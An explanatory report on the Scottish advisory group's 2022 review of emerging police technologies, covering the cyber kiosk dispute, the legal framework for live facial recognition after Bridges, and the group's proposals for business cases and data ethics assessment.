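# The final report of Scotland's Independent Advisory Group on Emerging Technologies in Policing

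## Why was the advisory group set up, and how did it work?

The Independent Advisory Group on Emerging Technologies in Policing was a panel of academics, regulators, lawyers and police officials. It advised Scottish ministers on how the police should adopt tools such as facial recognition, drones and artificial intelligence. Its chair was Liz Aston, a criminologist at Edinburgh Napier University and director of the Scottish Institute for Policing Research. The group sent ministers an interim report on 24 June 2022 and its final report that November. The Scottish Government published the final report on 22 February 2023, and Edinburgh Napier University (2023) announced it the same day. Although the report is dated 2023, it describes the law and police practice of 2022.

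The Scottish Government's *Independent review*, the group's final report, contains 18 recommendations under four themes. Eight deal with business cases and the steps for introducing a technology, three with transparency, public engagement and evaluation, four with legislation and policy, and three with oversight. The group directed most of the recommendations at Police Scotland, the national force, and at the Scottish Police Authority (SPA), the independent public body that governs the force, approves its larger purchases and runs forensic services. Scottish ministers and the Scottish Parliament control policing only as far as the UK Parliament has devolved it. The law on covert police technology and counter-terrorism comes from Westminster, so the group left both out, which excluded some of the most intrusive police tools.

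### The cyber kiosks

The group grew out of a dispute about Police Scotland's plan to use 41 "cyber kiosks", or digital triage devices. These are desktop computers with software from the company Cellebrite that lets a trained officer look through a phone, tablet or SIM card, bypassing passwords and encryption if necessary. Police Scotland wanted officers to use them to check seized phones, returning those that held nothing relevant and sending the rest to one of five Digital Forensics Hubs, where specialists extract the data. A senior detective told the Scottish Parliament that the hubs received as many as 15,000 devices a year, and that anecdotal evidence from other forces suggested more than 90% would no longer need to go there. The kiosks could also benefit victims and witnesses, some of whom were put off cooperating by the prospect of losing their phones for months.

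The force tried the kiosks out in Edinburgh and Stirling in 2016. The Scottish Parliament's *Report on Police Scotland's proposal to introduce the use of digital device triage systems* (2019), the work of its Justice Sub-Committee on Policing, gives the numbers: 195 phones and 262 SIM cards in Edinburgh, 180 devices in Stirling. Nobody told the owners that their phones were part of a trial. In Edinburgh officers did more than look. They could download a phone's contents, export them to a USB stick and search earlier downloads for names and numbers. (Police Scotland later decided that kiosk operators would only view data, although the machines are capable of exporting it.)

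Police counted the devices but kept no figures on why officers had seized them or whether the searches helped a prosecution. The sub-committee asked several times for the report on the Stirling trial before the force admitted, in March 2019, that there wasn't one. Yet police had described "excellent results" in Edinburgh and "mixed results" in Stirling in an email asking prosecutors to support a wider roll-out, and had based the request on the Edinburgh results alone.

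Police Scotland also had not assessed beforehand how the trials might affect people's rights. Two such assessments are now standard. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) identifies the risks in a planned use of personal data and the ways to reduce them. The law requires one before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. An equality and human rights impact assessment (EqHRIA) is Police Scotland's check of how a policy or tool would affect human rights and the groups that the Equality Act 2010 protects. The legal duty to complete a DPIA arrived with the Data Protection Act 2018, after the trials, but it did apply to the national roll-out planned for autumn 2018.

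The police and the SPA both defended the omission at first by saying the kiosks were nothing new. Kenneth Hogg, then the SPA's interim chief officer, told the sub-committee that officers would be doing in local stations "what they were already doing in regional hubs". That was roughly right about the software, but it left out who would now be using it and how often. The defence also depended on somebody having assessed the hubs, and nobody had done so.

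The purchase received as little scrutiny as the trials. The contract for 41 kiosks came to £444,821 including VAT, just under the £500,000 threshold above which the SPA's chief officer had to approve spending. Running costs of £101,000 would have taken the total above that threshold, but the SPA normally counted only the capital cost. According to the sub-committee, the SPA awarded the contract on 6 April 2018, and its board approved the plan containing the kiosks on 2 May. Police Scotland wrote no specific business case for the SPA to consider. It also began training 410 officers before anyone had settled whether the law allowed them to use the kiosks.

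### The argument over the law

Police Scotland named four possible sources of authority for searching a phone: common law, statute, a court warrant, and the owner's consent. Where it had neither consent nor a warrant, the force relied on two Scottish court decisions, which it took to mean that a power to seize an item includes a power to examine it. The Scottish Criminal Bar Association thought this read too much into both cases. One depended on the wording of a particular statute. The other was about whether an electronic notepad counted as a "document" under drugs legislation, and the police in that case had a warrant.

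The underlying law was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life to prevent crime, but only under law clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them. The Scottish Human Rights Commission, the campaign groups Privacy International and Open Rights Group, and others argued that two cases and a patchwork of statutes did not meet that standard. They wanted a clearer law, a binding code or a warrant requirement first, but none told the sub-committee that kiosks could never comply.

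Police Scotland's interpretation of the advice it received then became a separate dispute. It had hoped for support from the Crown Office, Scotland's prosecution service. Scottish Legal News' *Police legal bill for abandoned cyber kiosks could rise further* reports that the Crown Office replied on 30 January 2019 that broad guidance on police powers would be "inappropriate", because it advises only on whether evidence is admissible in particular cases. Police Scotland told the sub-committee that it considered this position supportive. That was a generous reading, though it had some basis, because prosecutors had set out much the same powers of seizure.

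The force next obtained and published a legal opinion from an independent senior barrister, Murdo MacLeod QC. At a meeting with outside groups in November 2019, minuted by Police Scotland (2019), some participants asked to see the force's internal legal advice as well. A police representative answered that it was privileged and that nothing in MacLeod's opinion contradicted it. The advisory group's legal specialists later reviewed the opinion in the Scottish Government's *Legal frameworks and ethical standards workstream report*. MacLeod had cited Canadian Supreme Court rulings that distinguish searching a device from searching a place, noted that the Scottish legal authorities were dated, and named legislation and a code of practice as best practice. The specialists found that calling such an opinion clear and unambiguous meant reading it "in as narrow a way as possible", and that it was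 "concerning" that the force considered the matter closed. Judging by their account of the opinion, the criticism seems fair, because a lawyer can hold that a power exists and still advise that the law needs work, and Police Scotland acted only on the view that the power existed.

By the time the sub-committee reported in April 2019, the chief constable, Iain Livingstone, had halted the roll-out. Its members supported the force's aim of tackling digital crime but said the kiosks should stay unused until the legal framework was clear and key stakeholders had agreed the impact assessments. They criticised the SPA at least as strongly, saying it had failed to ask "the most basic questions" about legality. The advisory group similarly wrote later that the amount of parliamentary scrutiny was arguably a symptom of weak SPA oversight in 2018, but that this oversight had improved significantly since.

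Police Scotland wrote the missing assessments, published material on its legal basis and completed the roll-out in August 2020. In June 2021 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Mobile phone data extraction by police in Scotland*, which found the force's policies on kiosks largely compliant. However, the hubs, where the extraction happens, had no DPIA, and the force could not show by any externally validated standard that its extraction methods were reliable. The ICO made six recommendations, including that the police, the Crown Office and the SPA work out which of them is legally responsible for the data. The pandemic had kept its investigators from watching any live searches, so the favourable finding on kiosk policies rests on documents and interviews.

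In internal reviews in 2021, Police Scotland accepted much of the criticism. It acknowledged that it had not thought enough about public concern, and that a business case and both assessments at the outset would have prepared it for the problems that followed. The force kept the kiosks. Police Scotland (2025) still listed 41 of them and publishes monthly data on their use.

### Remit and members

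Humza Yousaf, then justice secretary, announced the group while giving evidence to the same sub-committee on 13 June 2019. He wanted an independently chaired body to look beyond the kiosks to future technologies, so that the police would have the powers they needed and "the right safeguards to protect the rights of the individual". Partly because of the pandemic, the group did not meet until 15 December 2020.

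Ministers asked the advisory group whether the legal or ethical frameworks needed updating to keep Police Scotland's use of emerging technologies compatible with human rights, equality and other law. The terms of reference also covered the likely effect of new tools on preventing and detecting crime, good practice elsewhere, and whether suitable bodies existed to oversee the tools' introduction. By asking about compliance "both in application and in spirit", ministers invited the group to go beyond the legal minimum.

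The Scottish Government's published membership list has 13 seats. Aston and three other professors held four of them. Regulators and inspectors held another four: the ICO (in an advisory role), the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the police inspectorate and the office of the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, a post created by a 2020 Act to oversee police use of data such as fingerprints and facial images. The other five went to the SPA, Police Scotland's chief digital information officer, the Crown Office, a past president of the Law Society of Scotland, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies. Government officials served as the secretariat.

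Much of the work took place in four smaller workstreams, which brought in extra members and each wrote a report.

| Workstream | Chair | Chair's employer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal frameworks and ethical standards | Angela Daly | University of Dundee |
| Evidence and scientific standards | Bill Buchanan | Edinburgh Napier University |
| Consultation and public engagement | Kirsty-Louise Campbell | Police Scotland |
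| Oversight, scrutiny and review | Scott Ross | Scottish Police Authority |

The last two workstreams in the table weaken the review's claim to independence. A police official led the work on how the police should consult the public, and four of that workstream's eleven members came from the force. An SPA official led the work on whether oversight of the police, which is largely the SPA's job, was good enough, even though the SPA's failure to ask questions was part of the reason for the review.

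Involving the police helped because insiders know how a project moves through the force and where it goes wrong. Daly's workstream credited Police Scotland with valuable insight into its "operational practices and deficits". The workstream still produced the sharp passage about the MacLeod opinion, even though Police Scotland and the Crown Office both had people on it. Recommendations that the police helped to write may also be more practical for them to carry out.

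The group's balance matters more because it had few outside critics. The Scottish Human Rights Commission and Open Rights Group, two of the main objectors to the kiosks, contributed early on but are not listed among the final members. In *Human Rights and New Technologies in Policing*, submitted while it was still a member, the commission called it "concerning" that Scotland had no clear and explicit legal framework for new police technology (Scottish Human Rights Commission, 2021). The group later concluded that there were no significant legislative gaps. Amnesty International and a national organisation for ethnic minorities could not take up places on the main group, although each had someone on a workstream. One critic, Diego Quiroz, stayed throughout. He had given evidence against the kiosks for the human rights commission and sat on the group for the biometrics commissioner's office.

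### Evidence and definition

The full group met ten times, the last time on 27 October 2022. Its public call for evidence ran from 5 July to 4 October 2021 and drew only 13 responses, including some from technology companies and academics. The group relied more heavily on research it commissioned from the University of Stirling through the Scottish Institute for Policing Research, which Aston directs.

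The Stirling team, led by Niall Hamilton-Smith, worked from January to July 2022. Its report, the Scottish Government's *Review of emerging technologies in policing*, with Irena Connon as first author, asked five things:

- what social and ethical problems particular technologies raise
- what legal questions they raise
- what earlier trials and existing standards suggest about good practice
- what the police could learn from health care and from services for children and families
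- what lessons the case law holds

To answer them, the team systematically searched the academic literature on policing, reviewed policy and practice reports, ran a second academic search on the other sectors, and mapped the relevant law and cases. The discussion of social and ethical problems draws on 173 documents, including 59 on electronic databases, 55 on biometric identification systems and 52 on surveillance and tracking devices.

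All of this was desk research, so it could show what had gone right or wrong with a technology elsewhere, but could not measure how it performed in Scotland. Connon and her colleagues also found much less evidence on how to introduce these tools well than on the problems they cause. The group asked for more time mainly because of the pandemic and a delay in securing the research, and the interim report went to ministers before the Stirling team had finished.

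The team also supplied the group's definition of an emerging technology, which has four parts. Such a technology usually has digital components and handles data, often personal data. It is normally made up of several technologies. It may count as emerging because it combines existing parts into a new application, moves them into a new service or uses them to create new flows of information. It may be at any stage from an idea to a recent introduction, including tools expected within five to ten years.

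Under the third part of that definition, the kiosks were an emerging technology even though the hubs already had similar software. This rules out the argument that a mere change of use needs no assessment. But the definition also covers a shared database, a drone and a security robot that no Scottish force owns, which makes it hard to be specific about any of them. The group admitted that its comments are in places "quite general" about technologies when it would have been preferable to examine particular uses. Use matters because a drone looking for a missing hillwalker raises very different privacy questions from the same drone over a protest.

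The group acknowledged other limits. Because ministers had asked it to look for gaps, it spent more time on risks than on benefits. It considered only the law then in force, not UK Government bills on data protection and human rights. Illness, childcare and stretched resources limited some members' contributions. Some organisations withdrew, others declined to join, and input from charities and civil society was weaker than the group had hoped. Aston added that the recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of individual members or their organisations. Police Scotland's participation therefore did not commit the force to any of the 18 recommendations.

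## Did the report find that the law was good enough?

The advisory group found the law good enough for most of what Police Scotland was doing in 2022, but was less sure about what the force might do next. It called existing law "a decent basis for Police Scotland to exercise their powers" and found no "significant legislative gaps". But it preferred binding rules for live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. It also preferred them for some uses of AI, particularly predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who may be involved.

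### The law that already applied

Scotland has no statute specifically about facial recognition or police AI. Police Scotland relies on general powers to prevent and detect crime, and other laws restrict how it may use those powers. The group's legal workstream wrote a detailed account of these laws, which the Scottish Government published.

Under the Human Rights Act 1998 (section 6), the police and other public bodies break the law if they breach the European Convention on Human Rights. The most relevant right is Article 8, on private life, which was also central to the cyber kiosk dispute. An intrusion must have a clear basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, so the police should use the least invasive method that works. Watching a crowd can also affect freedom of expression and assembly, since people may avoid a protest if they expect the police to identify them. The workstream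 advised Police Scotland to assume that Article 8 applies whenever a technology collects data that could identify someone, alone or combined with other data.

The Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies, when they make decisions, to properly consider how to end discrimination, make opportunities more equal and improve relations between different groups. This is called the public sector equality duty. Scottish regulations from 2012 also require them to assess how a new policy would affect equality, and to publish the results. The police therefore have to find out whether a tool works less well on some groups. The duty does not by itself ban such a tool, but other parts of the Act prohibit discrimination.

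Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers personal data that the police use for law enforcement. It treats biometric data as sensitive when the police use it to identify someone. They then need either the person's consent, which is rarely practical, or proof that the processing is "strictly necessary", meaning that it meets a pressing social need that they could not reasonably meet by less intrusive means. They must also satisfy one of several listed legal conditions and have a suitable policy document. This test is hard for live facial recognition to meet, because the software processes the face of everyone who walks past, and few of them will be on a watchlist.

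When the group reported, the same Act also barred the police from letting a machine alone make a decision that had an adverse legal effect on someone, or significantly affected them, unless the law required or authorised it. Even then, the police had to tell the person, who could ask for a human to step in. These limits do little to restrict live facial recognition if an officer checks each match before acting, because a person then makes the decision.

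The UK Parliament has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the strict rule only for significant decisions that draw on sensitive data. The police may automate other significant decisions if they provide safeguards such as human review. The Scottish Police Authority (2025) covered the Act, then still a bill, in its research on live facial recognition. The group had anticipated an earlier bill, and wanted Scottish authorities to keep to EU data protection standards even if UK law stopped requiring them. The law on children's rights, however, has become stricter. Since July 2024, Scottish public authorities have had to comply with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child when they use powers from Acts of the Scottish Parliament.

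The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's code of practice is the only part of this framework that is both Scottish and specific to biometrics. It came into force on 16 November 2022, just as the group was finishing its work. The code sets out 12 principles for handling biometric data, including lawful authority, necessity and proportionality. It applies to Police Scotland, the SPA and the body that investigates complaints against the police. Its definition of biometric data is wider than the one in data protection law and includes photographs.

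The code has more legal weight than guidance but less than an ordinary statute. The Scottish Government's edition of the final report explains that a breach does not in itself give anyone grounds to sue. But a court must consider whether the police complied with the code when it decides if they obtained evidence improperly. The commissioner can also issue a compliance notice and report a body that ignores it to the Court of Session.

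### What the Bridges judgment required

The leading case on how these general laws apply to live facial recognition comes from Wales. South Wales Police had scanned faces in public places, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took the force to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that the force had acted unlawfully in three respects:

- Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law".
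- Its data protection impact assessment did not deal properly with the risks to people's rights.
- It had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which breached the equality duty.

The court applied the principle that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be. However, it did not outlaw live facial recognition, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning had been disproportionate. Nor did it require an Act of Parliament, so a police force could fix the first defect by publishing clear enough policies.

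The group noted that *Bridges* does not bind Scottish courts. A Scottish judge would probably still take it seriously, because the same human rights, equality and data protection Acts apply in Scotland. The biometrics code alone would be unlikely to satisfy the *Bridges* test, because an instruction to act proportionately does not specify whom an officer should put on a watchlist.

A later judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' 2023 ruling in *Glukhin v Russia*, carries more weight in Scottish courts because the Human Rights Act requires them to take account of that court's rulings. In a letter to MSPs, *Criminal Justice Committee* (2026), the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Brian Plastow, wrote that under this ruling, blanket use of live facial recognition to identify protesters violates their rights unless detailed rules and safeguards against arbitrary use are in place.

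### No significant gaps, but a preference for binding rules

The group's two conclusions are compatible if a "gap" means an activity that no law covers. Data protection, equality and human rights law all cover live facial recognition, but they lack detail, and the group thought that binding codes "provide more clarity" than guidelines. Police Scotland was also not yet using the technology when the group reviewed the framework.

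Even so, the group's own legal chapter supports a less reassuring summary than "no significant gaps". In it, the group warns of further controversy over facial recognition, drones, body-worn cameras and AI because they lack a clear and explicit legal framework. It reports that some people outside the force think Scottish legislation may be insufficient for certain purposes. It also cites the Ryder Review, an independent study of biometrics law in England and Wales, which recommended a legally binding code for live facial recognition. After *Bridges*, whether the law is good enough depends partly on the rules for a particular deployment. Nobody had written those rules for Scotland, so the group could not have cleared live facial recognition in advance, and it did not try to. It said it would need to see "strong justifications" for any use.

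The group did not find "significant legislative gaps", but in Recommendation 12 it asked ministers, with the Biometrics Commissioner where appropriate, to "keep the legislative landscape under review". It also asked them to consider whether future uses of technology, such as live facial recognition and predictive policing, would benefit from statutory codes. It was firmer about robots, saying that if anyone planned to use "autonomous security robotic devices in policing for enforcement purposes", then "new legislation should be introduced in advance". Finally, the group asked the government to consider whether some uses of technology should be "categorically prohibited", either because no safeguards could make their risks acceptable or because they were "intrinsically incompatible with human rights".

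The group called outright for new law only on enforcement robots, which no Scottish force owned. Some of the press coverage missed this. The Independent's *New laws around police use of AI technologies advised* reported that the review had recommended introducing statutory codes. The headline of Scottish Legal News' *Facial recognition and AI should be governed by statutory codes* was just as firm, although the article itself said, accurately, only that codes "could be considered". Edinburgh Napier University, the chair's employer, used the same wording.

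The legal workstream had gone further than the full group on bans. In its report, which the Scottish Government published separately, it told Police Scotland that some technologies may pose unacceptably high risks "even if there may be a legal basis", and that live facial recognition may be a current example. It proposed adding "unacceptable risk" to the low, medium and high ratings in the force's data ethics process. It said the Scottish Parliament could instead, or as well, define unacceptable risk in law and name the technologies that pose it, much as the law prohibits torture absolutely.

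The full group kept the idea of prohibition but left the decision to the government, and didn't name any technology that might warrant a ban. It instead gave live facial recognition as an example of something that might need a code. The extra risk category does not appear among the 18 recommendations. The two texts are closer on AI. The workstream thought a binding code for police use "may be desirable", and the group asked ministers to consider one.

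### Publishing the legal basis

Recommendation 10 is that Police Scotland should "clearly specify the legal basis for using emerging technology", consult the main interested parties about it and publish it. The force already recorded a legal basis in its impact assessments. But lawyers can interpret the same powers differently, as they did over the kiosks, and outsiders can't test an interpretation they haven't seen. The workstream also disapproved of leaving such disagreements for the courts to settle.

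The workstream also wanted the police to share the legal opinions behind their position. The group endorsed this in its discussion of the law, but recommendation 10 mentions only the legal basis. The omission matters because Police Scotland had refused to release its internal advice on the kiosks.

The Scottish Police Authority's *Police Scotland and SPA Joint Response to the IAG* (2023) supports recommendation 10 and describes it as part of current practice. It points to an agreement between the force and the Authority, which oversees it, that promotes "a clear public narrative, including assurance on any legal compliance". This is weaker than what the group asked for, because a public assurance that something is lawful does not let anyone check the reasoning.

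### The Scottish Government's reply

The government replied no later than 15 June 2023, the date of a joint paper that reprints its answers. In the Scottish Government's *Policing emerging technologies report*, ministers responded only to recommendations 12 and 13, the two addressed to them. Recommendation 13 concerned guidance on business cases. Ministers said they would not "look to accept the other sixteen recommendations", comment on them or direct the police in responding. They had therefore commissioned a review of police technology and taken no position on most of its recommendations, including number 10, though there is a reasonable constitutional argument for leaving policing bodies to answer for themselves.

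On recommendation 12, the Scottish Government promised to keep the position under review and said it was "happy to discuss" the merits of statutory codes with the police. It knew of no current police technology that posed the level of risk the group had in mind. It suggested that a code or a new framework could set ethical, legal and safety standards for future tools, which might avoid the need for bans "in many, if not all, cases". The government left out the sentence about robots when it reproduced recommendation 12, and did not reply to that sentence.

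### Live facial recognition in 2025 and 2026

Police Scotland had still not used live facial recognition by late 2026, so no court has tested the group's finding against it. But the force has moved closer to using it. After a public consultation, it signalled in September 2025 that it would continue work on the technology. In August 2026, in a discussion about football disorder, its chief constable, Jo Farrell, told the justice secretary, Neil Gray, that the technology was under "active consideration". O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Live facial recognition under 'active consideration' for football disorder* that the force planned a demonstration for that November. Any deployment would first need a business case, which the police do not expect to submit to the SPA before 2027–28.

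Plastow wants the Scottish Parliament to pass a law first, though he has argued that the technology could help the police find sex offenders and tackle organised crime. In his March 2026 letter he called primary legislation the "gold standard", specific provisions in his own code the "silver", and the position in England and Wales, where forces were relying on common law powers, "bronze". Then, in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) in UK Policing* (2026), he formally asked Gray to consider a bill. He argued that an Act would have more democratic legitimacy than a revised code and would give the police legal certainty "that cannot easily be challenged in the courts". He was also backing a resolution that the governing SNP had passed at its conference in October 2025.

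Gray (2026) replied on 11 June that any commitment to consider primary legislation would be "premature". He pointed out that no decision was close and that the UK Government was still preparing its own framework, which Scotland could study. He also argued that the Scottish Parliament had chosen a code in 2020 partly so the rules could adapt to new kinds of biometrics.

That is a respectable case. *Bridges* did not demand a statute, and Scotland has an independent commissioner whose remit includes facial images. The 2020 Act allows the code to make different provisions for different purposes, so Plastow could write specific rules on watchlists and locations into it. The SPA has also said that any rollout would need a dedicated code of practice covering deployment, watchlists and what the police tell the public, according to Holyrood's *‘No place in Scotland’ for live facial recognition, charity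 warns police force*. Those are much the same subjects on which South Wales Police fell short. (Amnesty International, the charity in the headline, opposes any use at all.)

The police have also shown that they can act without new legislation. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software that UK forces use to search stored images of faces. The software produced more false matches for some groups, most of all for black women. According to Plastow, Police Scotland immediately suspended its use of it and was the only UK force to do so.

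The weakness of the existing approach is that it depends on each force to ask the right questions. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Essex Police had failed to consider whether its live facial recognition might discriminate, and the force suspended the system in March 2026 after accuracy and bias risks emerged. Essex had the same equality duty that South Wales Police breached, and it had the *Bridges* judgment to guide it. A new statute would not guarantee compliance either, although a statute with an active regulator might catch such failures sooner. Plastow has a staff of three and has warned that he could not handle the complaints he would expect if Police Scotland went ahead without legislation.

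It is also unclear how much say MSPs would have over a revised code. Plastow told them that the regulations to bring it into effect would not need a full vote of the Parliament, but Gray wrote in the letter that they would be "affirmative" regulations, which need the Parliament's approval. Under either procedure, MSPs could only accept or reject the text, whereas they could amend a bill line by line.

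Press reports can make the ministers' position look less settled than it is. In June, Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) emphasised that the government intended to ensure any use was lawful before deployment began. That was fair, but a reader might have taken it as a promise to legislate first, which Gray had declined to make. In November, O'Sullivan's *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (2026) reported the government's repeated line that lawful use is "an operational matter for Police Scotland", subject to data protection law, human rights law and the code. Both articles describe the same policy, to which the June letter adds only that ministers will look at what Westminster does.

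On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called the existing requirements a "patchwork" and announced a specific law for England and Wales. The law would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against forces that broke the rules, and ministers would issue a statutory code. Much of the patchwork consists of UK Acts that the advisory group had called a decent basis three years earlier. However, the Home Office did not claim that police use had been unlawful, so it and the group differ mainly in how clear they expect the law to be.

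William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, responded that Scotland was heading for a "perilous position" as one of the few countries in Europe without primary legislation on the subject. He worried most that Police Scotland would decide for itself what counts as necessary and proportionate. For example, Metropolitan Police figures in Plastow's March letter work out at about 1,900 faces scanned for every arrest, and Scotland has no rule on whether that is acceptable. Webster called the biometrics code "a poor substitute for primary legislation". But he agreed that ministers had described the law correctly, and that nothing now stops Police Scotland from buying the equipment and using it.

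Webster knows the advisory group's work well, because he and five others wrote the University of Stirling research that it commissioned and the Scottish Government published. His warning is therefore informed, but it is not an outsider's view of the review. He was also comparing Scotland with a law that nobody had yet seen. A week later, in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the Home Office's plan but asked about the same details on which he finds Scotland lacking: how the plan would measure necessity and proportionality, and how much of it would be in the Act rather than the code.

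Whatever Police Scotland decides, Plastow would have no oversight if other UK forces working in Scotland used live facial recognition there, because his Act does not cover them. One of these forces, the British Transport Police, already has access to the technology. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*, reported that Plastow complained in September 2026 that Scottish officials had made "no tangible progress" on this. Data protection and human rights law would still apply to those forces, but the code that ministers cite as Scotland's particular safeguard would not.

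## How was a new technology to be assessed and bought?

The law leaves Police Scotland to judge whether a particular tool is necessary and proportionate, so how and when the force makes that judgement matters a lot. The advisory group mainly proposed adding a chapter on ethics and human rights to the business case, the document in which the force asks for money. It also backed a process that Police Scotland was already developing to identify the riskiest uses of data.

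### From idea to contract

The group's oversight workstream described the usual route in the Scottish Government's *Oversight, scrutiny and review workstream report*. An idea starts as a "project potential assessment", a form covering its likely benefits, risks, costs and timescale. If internal boards accept it, staff write an initial business case, which compares several ways of carrying out the idea and considers the effects on privacy, equality and human rights. The SPA's resources committee discusses this version but does not approve it. The full business case then recommends one option and goes through five internal boards before the SPA decides whether to fund it.

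The full business case follows the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on project appraisal. It has five parts, each called a "case":

- The strategic case explains how the project fits the organisation's plans.
- The economic case considers value to the public, including wider social and environmental effects.
- The commercial case covers whether the organisation can reach a workable deal with a supplier.
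- The financial case shows whether it can afford the project.
- The management case sets out how it will deliver, monitor and evaluate the project.

The workstream found "limited opportunity" in this model to assess ethics. Staff attached the impact assessments to the business case, but the workstream could not tell which section should report the advice of the force's ethics panels. The economic case has room for social effects, so a careful author could discuss ethics there. But none of the five cases requires a conclusion on whether the police should have the tool at all.

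### The sixth case

Recommendation 2 in the Scottish Government's edition of the final report is that business cases should contain evidence of a technology's ethical and human rights impact and "a proportionate judgement" on adopting it. This "could take the form of" a sixth case, an optional separate chapter that the group believed would be a first for the UK.

The sixth case would draw on the data protection impact assessment, the equality and human rights impact assessment, and similar assessments of the effects on children, island communities and people on low incomes. It would also use advice from independent experts and ethics panels, and the results of the force's data ethics process. Its author would then have to weigh all of this together.

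Under the workstream's proposal, a project would not need a sixth case if an initial check found low ethical risk. Staff would only record that finding. An appendix to the workstream's report sets out a draft of this check, which starts with five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the change is new to Scottish policing. If any answer was yes, staff would score the project on ten subjects, including equality, legality and public confidence, with up to three points for opportunity and three for threat. The result would determine how much consultation and scrutiny the project received.

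This scoring is less exact than it looks. The draft does not explain how to combine the opportunity and threat totals, so a large benefit might cancel out a serious harm. Its example for equality rates impact partly by how many legally protected characteristics, such as race or disability, a project affects. One or two suggests a low impact and six to nine a major one, although a tool could do grave harm to people of a single race. Disproportionate harm to one group also earns the top rating, so the two criteria can give the same tool conflicting ratings.

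In their joint response of June 2023, Police Scotland and the Scottish Police Authority said they "broadly support" recommendation 2. They thought a sixth case might be beneficial but might not always be necessary, because the existing five could cover the same points. They also saw a risk of "the process taking priority over the application of balanced judgement".

The first objection largely doesn't apply to the proposal, which already exempted low-risk projects. The second is stronger, since officials can fill in a scoring sheet without thinking hard about the answers. But the problem with the cyber kiosks was too little process. Scott Ross, the SPA official who had chaired the workstream that proposed the sixth case, was one of the two people who presented this less enthusiastic reply.

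In Recommendation 13, the advisory group asked ministers to consider a similar approach for every public body in Scotland by changing the Scottish Public Finance Manual, their guidance on handling public money. The Scottish Government promised only to review the manual "internally to see if any learning can be gained", including from an ethics case, and gave no deadline. Ministers pointed out that the five-case model applies to many kinds of policies and projects, which is a reason for caution about redesigning it around police technology. It is unclear whether the review led to any change.

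### Proportionality or precaution

The workstream also proposed a test for deciding when the evidence is uncertain. It warned against "overemphasis" on the precautionary principle, which it said some people take to mean rejecting any new tool without persuasive evidence that it carries no risk of future harm. On that reading, it argued, the police would be unlikely to adopt anything. It preferred a "proportionality principle", under which decision-makers consider:

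1. the tool's purpose and its benefits for people's safety and wellbeing
2. whether it is lawful, particularly where it intrudes on private life
3. the evidence of future benefits against the evidence of future harms
4. affordability and best value
5. what the police can do to reduce the harms.

The workstream criticised a version of the precautionary principle that few people would support, one that demands proof of no risk at all. The final report noted that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines the principle more narrowly, in terms of small risks of catastrophic harm. A moderate version would require better evidence as the possible harm grows, and the group recommended much the same for its evidence reviews.

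The five considerations also leave out whether a less intrusive method would work, which is a central question in law. Staff would have to deal with it under lawfulness. Police Scotland's own data ethics process is clearer on this point, as it includes the question of whether the technology would improve on a non-technological alternative.

Some members of the advisory group objected to the language of balance. They argued that certain things, such as equality, "cannot be balanced or traded off against others". The final report kept the five considerations but changed some of the wording around them. The workstream had written of "balancing" individual rights with the need to protect citizens, and the group changed this to "taking into account" both.

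The objection holds for some rights. No benefit to an investigation can justify torture, and the police cannot defend direct race discrimination by showing that it helped them catch offenders. But the right to private life is not absolute, so somebody has to weigh the intrusion against its purpose. It makes sense to ask first whether the right at stake can be weighed against benefits, and to count the benefits only if it can.

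### The Data Ethics Governance Framework

Recommendation 4 was to introduce Police Scotland's *Data Ethics Governance Framework* (2022) as soon as possible. The force had developed this procedure with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, and took a draft to an SPA committee in May 2022. It covers AI, biometrics, digital forensics and overt surveillance, but not covert surveillance. The final report lists seven steps:

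1. Ethics advisory panels discuss whether to develop the technology.
2. The project team completes a data ethics assessment at the planning stage.
3. An internal design authority comments on the design, and an internal oversight group follows the project throughout.
4. A triage determines whether the project needs extra scrutiny.
5. The internal oversight group examines high-risk projects.
6. An independent group examines high-risk projects.
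7. Staff monitor the technology after deployment.

The triage consists of eleven questions, each with a high, medium or low answer. The workstream's report prints them in full. Five of them, shortened, are:

| Question | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Where do people make the decisions? | The tool's predictions or recommendations take effect automatically | The tool collects or displays data for people to interpret |
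| How novel is the project? | No force has tried it, or others have had substantial problems | Several forces use something similar without significant problems |
| What data does it use? | Highly sensitive data, such as health or stop-and-search records | Data that identifies nobody and raises no particular concern |
| How intrusive is the police action that could follow? | Police interviews in person, or dramatically different surveillance | Little or no change from existing practice |
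| Will it affect some groups more than others? | It targets particular groups, or several sources suggest it will | No evidence of this after a reasonable search |

The other six cover the project's scale, whether it greatly changes what the police can do, the quality of the data, data sharing, civil liberties and past public concern.

The framework has "no scientific formula" for turning eleven answers into one rating. Reviewers can therefore let a single serious answer decide the rating, but two reviewers could rate the same project differently. Small changes in the wording of the questions can also change an answer's risk level. Sharing data with one organisation for a new purpose is high risk in the workstream's version but only medium in the force's draft of April 2022.

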